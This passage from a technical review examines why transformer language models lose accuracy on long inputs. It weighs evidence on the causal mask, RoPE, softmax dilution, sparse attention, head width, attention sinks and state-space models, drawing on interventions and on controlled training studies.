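But more attention doesn't always improve accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to attend to the document containing the answer, its retrieval heads' attention to that document rose three times as much as under their own training method, and the model was no more accurate than under that method.

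### Mask or position encoding?

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came close to changing only the rotation of the evidence, and compared the effect with that of changing the mask. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The model did worst when the right pair was in the middle of the list. That pair also got less attention in layers 15 to 20, where the model seemed to do most of the retrieval.

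They tried three changes, each applied only to the right pair:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Give it the position numbers of the last pair | Some improvement, but the middle rarely matches the ends |
| Give it the position numbers of the first pair | Accuracy falls when the pair is near the end |
| In layers 2 to 8, stop it from reading any earlier text | Attention and accuracy rise at every position, and attention in the middle nearly matches the start |

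The first two results are expected if RoPE favours nearby text. The third is more surprising, because nothing changed directly in the retrieval layers. The early layers must have written something different into the residual stream, and the later layers used it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the causal mask leaves positional information in the stream, and that this information contributes to the bias.

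The improvement might have another cause. A pair in the middle of the list can normally pick up content from about 24 earlier pairs, and blocking its links to them keeps that content out of its vectors. The mask would still be responsible, since it determines what each pair can attend to, but the problem would be mixed content rather than a position signal. One could test this by blocking a wrong pair's links to earlier pairs and checking whether it also attracts attention.

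Yu and colleagues then looked for the position signal itself. They averaged the residual stream over 2,000 random texts and searched for individual numbers, or channels, that rise or fall steadily from the start of a text to the end. One is channel 213 in Mistral-7B. They found such channels even in a model with no position encoding, so the mask alone can produce them. Subtracting a fixed amount from channel 213 at one pair greatly increased the attention to that pair.

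Their remedy multiplies one such channel by a constant, only when computing the last token's attention. It improved accuracy on the lost-in-the-middle test by up to 15.2%. They chose the channel and the constant (0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1) by searching for the best result on 100 retrieval examples. A negative constant reverses the signal instead of weakening it, so a gain from a negative constant wouldn't simply mean that the model does better without position information. Still, the experiments with a single pair are good evidence that this channel affects where the model attends.

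In Vicuna-7B, rotary distance seems to explain the preference for later documents but not the dip in the middle. Ma and colleagues trained the model on documents in random order, which removed the dip, but accuracy still rose from 58.4% when the evidence was in the first document to 73.9% when it was in the last. Shrinking the steps by which RoPE rotates successive positions within the documents flattened this rise in the retrained model but deepened the U-shaped accuracy curve in the original.

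### Removing the heads that copy

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied position bias in random text, so that meaning couldn't affect the results. They repeated one token throughout the text, ended with it, and measured how strongly the model predicted each of the tokens that had followed it earlier. The bias differed between models. For example, Mistral's predictions were stronger for tokens that followed later occurrences, while Gemma's bias moved from the middle to the end as the number of repeats grew.

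They then removed the heads that most resembled induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the predictions more than removing the same number of random heads. These heads evidently help with copying. But the comparisons averaged over all positions, so they don't show whether these heads are the reason a model copies better from some places than others.

Bajaj and colleagues saw similar position biases in three models that rely mainly on a running summary of the text instead of full attention. So a position bias doesn't require softmax attention over the whole input. Like transformers with a causal mask, these models process text in one direction.

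### Lost in the Prompt Order

The most direct test of the causal mask compares two orders of the same prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a short passage. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

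The final position, where the model chooses its answer, can attend to both the passage and the options, whichever comes first. But when the options come first, the causal mask prevents their tokens from attending to the passage, so their vectors contain no information about which option fits it. The model then has to make the whole comparison at the final position.

Ok and Lee considered two other explanations. One is that the passage rarely comes last in training data. Instruction-tuned models should then have a larger gap than base models, since their training contains more prompts with the passage first, but the gaps were almost equal (14.1 and 14.7 points). Five worked examples of the bad order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results don't rule out training as the cause, because base models may already have learned the passage-first order and five examples may be too few to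 change that. The other explanation is that the passage makes a model forget the options, but the models repeated the options slightly more accurately in the bad order (94.7% against 93.5%).

Ok and Lee also tested models that read in both directions. BERT and similar models had a gap of only 0.02 points. This may be weak evidence, because Ok and Lee compare them to small Mamba models that score near chance, so the BERT-like models may have had little accuracy to lose. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read in both directions within a block, is a better comparison, and its gap was also close to zero.

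Three interventions then changed what the options could read, or what their vectors contained:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with the options blocked from reading the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with option vectors patched in from the good order | 60.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

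Blocking lowered the score by 26.8 points, which is nearly twice the gap between the two orders and more than the explanation predicts. In both the blocked prompt and the bad order, the answer options can't attend to the passage. The blocked prompt still did 12 points worse, even though its question could attend to the passage. The extra loss probably comes from the intervention itself, as with the masked filler in the tests of length. Blocking a similar number of other links would show how much damage the intervention does.

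Patching is a better test because it is an attempt to repair the failure. Ok and Lee ran each question in both orders and copied the option vectors in the middle and later layers from the good order into the bad one. If the options' lack of information about the passage were the whole problem, and the patch repaired it fully, accuracy should have returned to about 69%. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, which closed 40% of the gap. The share of the gap closed varied from about 10% on the science questions in SciQ to about 51% on RACE-M, a set of reading tests for middle schools.

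The partial recovery supports the claim that the options' missing information causes part of the loss. Nearly nine points remain, so the mask's effect on the options may not be the whole explanation. Some of those points could still be due to the mask. The question also comes before the passage in the bad order, but Ok and Lee patched only the options. They also left the earlier layers unchanged, and the copied vectors may carry position information that is wrong for their new place, like the signal in channel 213. The remaining gap could also have nothing to do with the mask, and this experiment can't distinguish that from an incomplete repair.

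The 40% could also be too high. In the later layers of the good run, the right option's vector may already mark it as the answer, so the patch could give the model the result of the comparison instead of the information it needs to make the comparison. Patching in option vectors computed with an unrelated passage would at least show how much of the gain depends on the right evidence.

Repeating the options after the passage recovered more, 8.2 points or 56% of the gap. The prompt remains ordinary text, so this method needs no access to the model's internals. The second copy of the options can attend to the passage, but it is also closer to the answer, which could help for other reasons. Repeating the options before the passage would be a useful control.

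Letting the model reason in writing before it answers should also help, because the tokens it generates can attend to both the options and the passage. In Gemini 3 Flash, this reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0. In the open models, the gap fell to 7.5 points, but Ok and Lee scored those answers differently, and accuracy in the good order was also much lower, so the two gaps aren't fully comparable.

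The passages averaged only about 70 to 305 tokens, so these aren't long-context failures. The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with the shortest passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones, though the datasets also differ in difficulty and style. The same limit applies at 100,000 tokens. When the model processes a clause on page 2 of a contract, it can't use an amendment on page 299.

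Ok and Lee gave models five passages, one of which contained the answer, and placed the question either before or after them. The models scored 15.1 points higher on word overlap with the correct answer when the question came after the passages. The mask lets passage tokens use the question to judge what is relevant only when the question comes first, but the models evidently made little use of this. However, a question at the end is also right next to where the model writes its answer, so the mask may not be the only reason for the difference.

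The U-shaped pattern varies between texts, even though the mask and the position encoding stay the same. In small networks trained by Wu and colleagues, it appeared only when the training data was biased towards both ends. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trace it to the mix of retrieval demands in training.

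## Does the failure go away when the architecture is changed?

Patching and blocking show how a trained model arrives at its answer, but not whether the architecture forced it to learn that method. Suppose a model answers 7130 instead of 4821, and stopping the rotation of one head's keys corrects the answer. This shows that rotation matters in that head of that model. With other training data, the same architecture might have learned to find codes with a head that hardly depends on rotation, and might never have made the error.

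A change to a trained model can also fail simply because the rest of the network had adapted to the original design. This may have happened when Gao and colleagues sharpened Llama's attention. A model trained with sharper attention from the start could still benefit from it.

A stronger test is to train several models from scratch on the same data, varying only one component. If one model handles long inputs better, the component is responsible, unless the difference comes from random variation between training runs. The effect may still be indirect, because changing a component also changes what the rest of the model learns.

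### Attention with exact zeros

Softmax gives every token some weight, which is what makes dilution possible. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced it with a function called entmax, which can give a token exactly nothing. In the version they used, the weight of position i is

aᵢ = max(0, sᵢ/2 − τ)²

where sᵢ is its score and τ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, where softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If 100,000 more tokens with a score of 0 join the text, the entmax weights stay the same, but the largest softmax weight falls below 0.0001.

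Entmax can also drop tokens that matter, because its rule is fixed while scores spread out as a text grows. Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax) therefore multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ before applying entmax, where n is the number of tokens. Each head computes β and γ from the content of the current position, and a negative γ softens the attention as the text gets longer.

The researchers trained small transformers to look up values by their keys in sequences of 64 tokens, then tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times as long. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048, and gave them a simple needle test. Scalable softmax, an earlier method, keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with length. The table gives accuracy in percent.

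| Attention | Exact zeros | Scores scaled with length | Lookup, 16,384 tokens | Lookup, 65,536 tokens | Needle, 16,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | No | No | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Scalable softmax | No | Yes | 90.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | Yes | No | 66.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | Yes | Yes | 99.0 | 95.3 | 97.4 |

Exact zeros alone hardly helped on the needle test, while scaling alone recovered most of the loss. ASEntmax, which combines the two, did best, but it also scales more flexibly than scalable softmax, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the zeros.

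The gains also depend on the task. Scalable softmax was better than ASEntmax at copying sequences 64 times as long as those in training (95.8% against 86.6%). No method could sort lists eight times the training length. On a harder needle test, ASEntmax scored only 25.4% at 8,000 tokens.

In the models in the table, half of the heads had no position encoding and the other half had a penalty that grows with distance. None of the models used RoPE. This mixture worked better than the alternatives for every kind of attention that Vasylenko and colleagues tried, including softmax.

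### Twelve kinds of attention in one transformer

*Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) compared 12 attention mechanisms in the same transformer of about 353 million parameters, with parameter counts differing by at most 0.12%. Each model trained on about 275 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, with the same learning rate. Each then had to complete "L=" after "L=169428" had appeared once among similar equations for the other 25 letters. Longer inputs still used only 26 letters.

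Retrieval declined rapidly beyond 4,096 tokens with softmax attention, and also with entmax, this time with RoPE. The failures of sigmoid and squared ReLU attention are more surprising, because both weight each token independently, so filler can't take weight from the evidence. Squared ReLU can also give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Removing the competition for attention therefore wasn't enough to prevent the failure in this model.

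Only Nakanishi's mechanism, screening, found every target at every length up to 131,072 tokens. It rescales queries and keys to unit length, gives zero weight to any pair whose similarity is below a learned threshold, and doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. Each head also learns how far back to attend, and heads that attend far back use no position encoding.

Putting RoPE back into screening made retrieval worse, and removing the learned reach made it much worse. But even with RoPE and unlimited reach, screening's perplexity didn't rise suddenly beyond the training length, as it did in the other RoPE models with full attention. Nakanishi concludes that RoPE alone doesn't explain that rise. This seems right, though the result also suggests that RoPE contributes to the retrieval failures. The effect of replacing softmax is harder to isolate, because screening changes the lengths of the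 vectors, the threshold and the size of the output all at once. Each mechanism was also trained only once.

In both studies, the long inputs were far longer than any in training. The models people use have usually had some training at the lengths where they fail, so an architecture change that fixes failures beyond the training length may do little for these models.

### Small design choices in larger models

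Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 170,000 GPU hours. All the models read the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then another 10 billion in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. They differed in four choices that developers of well-known models have made:

- normalising queries and keys before taking their dot product (QK norm)
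- letting several heads share keys and values
- limiting three of every four layers to the last 4,096 tokens
- starting with training texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

On HELMET at 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and the number of these architectural choices in a model explained 67% of the variation. Limiting most layers to nearby text lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose attention heads had their own keys and values, but by about 9 points when heads shared them. Even after training on 50 billion tokens of long texts, the worst design scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

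So architecture can matter a great deal when the data are the same. But part of the gap between the best and worst models has nothing to do with length, because they were already 18 points apart at 8,000 tokens (60.8 versus 42.9). Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the best model lost 4.4 points and the worst lost 13.0. Only this further loss is clearly due to longer inputs.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the best model was also the largest, with 8.1 billion parameters. Some of the individual design choices lowered the score by one or two points, which is less than the difference between two models with the same design but different random starting weights (42.9 and 47.4).

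QK norm had the largest effect of the four. Removing it from the Olmo 3 design and moving another normalisation step together raised the score by 6 points. Models with QK norm also put less attention on a needle. Dilution is a possible explanation, because normalisation limits how far the evidence's attention scores can exceed the filler's. However, attention on the needle was at best slightly correlated with benchmark scores, and the models' retrieval heads looked similar.

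### Fewer, wider heads

If a head has too few dimensions to tell one key from hundreds of thousands of others, wider heads should help. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) tested this in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* by using fewer, wider heads, which kept computation and parameter count the same. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion in sequences of 262,144. The table shows average scores on RULER, a set of 13 mostly synthetic retrieval tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

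| Numbers per head | 0.6 billion parameters, three runs (standard deviation) | 3 billion parameters, one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 31.3 (7.8) | 35.9 |
| 256 | 35.5 (3.6) | 36.7 |
| 512 | 41.2 (5.9) | 50.9 |

Scores on short tasks hardly changed. In the smaller models, the runs varied so much that the 10-point advantage of the widest heads is only about 1.8 times its standard error. The advantage was bigger in the larger models, at 15 points, but each design was run only once. All the designs still got worse at the longest lengths.

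Widening only the queries and keys raised the smaller models' score to 37.8, while widening only the values left it at 31.3. This suggests that narrow heads are worse at finding the evidence than at passing it on.

The benefit of wider heads could come from having more unrotated dimensions for matching content instead of from width itself. RoPE rotated 64 dimensions in each full-attention head regardless of its width, which left half of the dimensions unrotated in a head of 128 and seven eighths in a head of 512. Training models with the same rotated share at each width would separate the two explanations.

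Wider heads also affect the rest of the network. When Tokui and colleagues froze all the attention matrices during training on long texts, models with heads of width 512 still gained 7.4 points over a baseline without that training, while those with heads of width 128 gained nothing. Letting the attention matrices change added about 2 points at every width, so much of the difference in how well the models adapted must have come through other parts, such as the feed-forward layers.

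### Removing the attention sink

Gated attention gives a head another way to do nothing, by multiplying each number in the head's output by a value between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. The RULER score at 128,000 tokens, which is longer than the training length, was 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it.

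Among Bertsch and colleagues' models, those with stronger attention sinks did better on long inputs, which is evidence against the idea that sinks cause long-context failure. The result fits the view that a sink is useful when a head has no relevant tokens to attend to.

Some of the gated model's higher score may also come from better optimisation rather than better reading of long inputs. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) shows that the gate weakens the gradients that pass back through the sink during training, and notes that gated models train more stably.

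Softmax doesn't make a strong sink inevitable. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) kept softmax in a model with 152 million parameters, normalised each head's output, and still weakened the sink considerably.

Small experiments can miss an effect that is clear in large models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms* also tested the gate in models of about a million parameters, where the sink's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. This drop was much smaller than the variation among the ungated runs, which ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. After 1,500 training steps, the gates were still mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large model.

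### Training as the rival cause

The same tiny models provide evidence for the opposite view. Training them to predict every token produced the sink of 31.6%, but training the same architecture only on the final answer produced one of 4.9%. Retrieval accuracy was 32–33% in both cases, barely above the 25% that a model would get by naming a random value from the text.

Training can also produce the U-shaped accuracy curve. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models were nearly perfect and tended to start with the first item. They did better on the most recent items when the task was to recall only the last one to seven. GPT-2 trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped curve.

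The architecture was the same each time, so it can't have produced the dip by itself. Unlike the data behind Wu and colleagues' U-shaped curve, these tasks didn't favour the start of the list, so the bias towards the start needs another explanation. A recurrent network, which also processes the list in one direction, showed the same bias, but T5, whose encoder processes it in both directions, didn't. The causal mask could explain the difference between GPT-2 and T5, but the two models differ in other ways.

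The dip may also depend on how much a small model can learn. Llama kept nearly perfect recall on the combined task, and only the order in which it listed the items changed. Lists of 64 nouns are very different from a 300-page contract. The experiment shows that training demands can create the curve, but it doesn't establish that they did so in large language models.

Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers with the strongest attention sinks. GPT-2 then lost its advantage in recalling items at the start of the list, while its recall of the last few items barely changed. But the disruption also lowered recall of the whole list, so the experiment doesn't isolate the sinks' effect on how recall varies with position.

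### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update at every token. They have no softmax weights to dilute, but they can lose evidence as the summary is updated. If one part of the summary keeps 99.9% of its content at each step, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. Training can slow this decay or make it selective, but the summary can still hold only a limited amount of information.

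Bajaj and colleagues tested retrieval in prompts of about 1,000 random tokens. Five short sequences shared a middle token, and the model had to complete one of them from its first two tokens. The transformers Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma usually ranked the right token highest, as did RecurrentGemma, a hybrid that combines a running summary with attention to nearby text. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, which have no attention, were less reliable, especially when the right sequence was near the end, where several of the transformers did best.

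The two families therefore share some position biases but don't fail identically. Comparing them can't isolate the effect of attention, because the models also differ in size and training data. Mamba had only 130 million parameters, while most of the transformers had 7 to 9 billion.

Hybrids are even harder to interpret. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context, uses a running summary in 69 of its 93 layers. It also uses gated attention, combines layers in a new way and has no position encoding, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores which change helped. *Do New Attention Mechanisms* trained tiny hybrids in a similar style, but they scored about 6% on a retrieval task where guessing gives 8.3%. They had not learned the task, so they provide no evidence about how hybrids fail.

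### Which causes have had this test?

| Suspected cause | Largest models trained for comparison | What remains mixed up with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax dilution | 420 million parameters | Scaling of scores, and lengths beyond training |
| RoPE | 420 million | The kind of attention it works with |
| Attention sink | 15 billion | More stable training |
| Head size | 3 billion | The share of each head that RoPE rotates |
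| Training demands | 1 billion | Limited capacity, and very short lists |

The causal mask is missing from the table because T5 differs from the other models in too many other ways. The other evidence about the mask comes from untrained networks, small theoretical models and interventions on trained models. A better comparison would train one model with the usual mask and another in which prompt tokens can attend to each other in both directions, with both still generating the answer one token at a time. Removing the mask entirely wouldn't be a fair test, because each token could then attend to the next one, which would make predicting it trivial.
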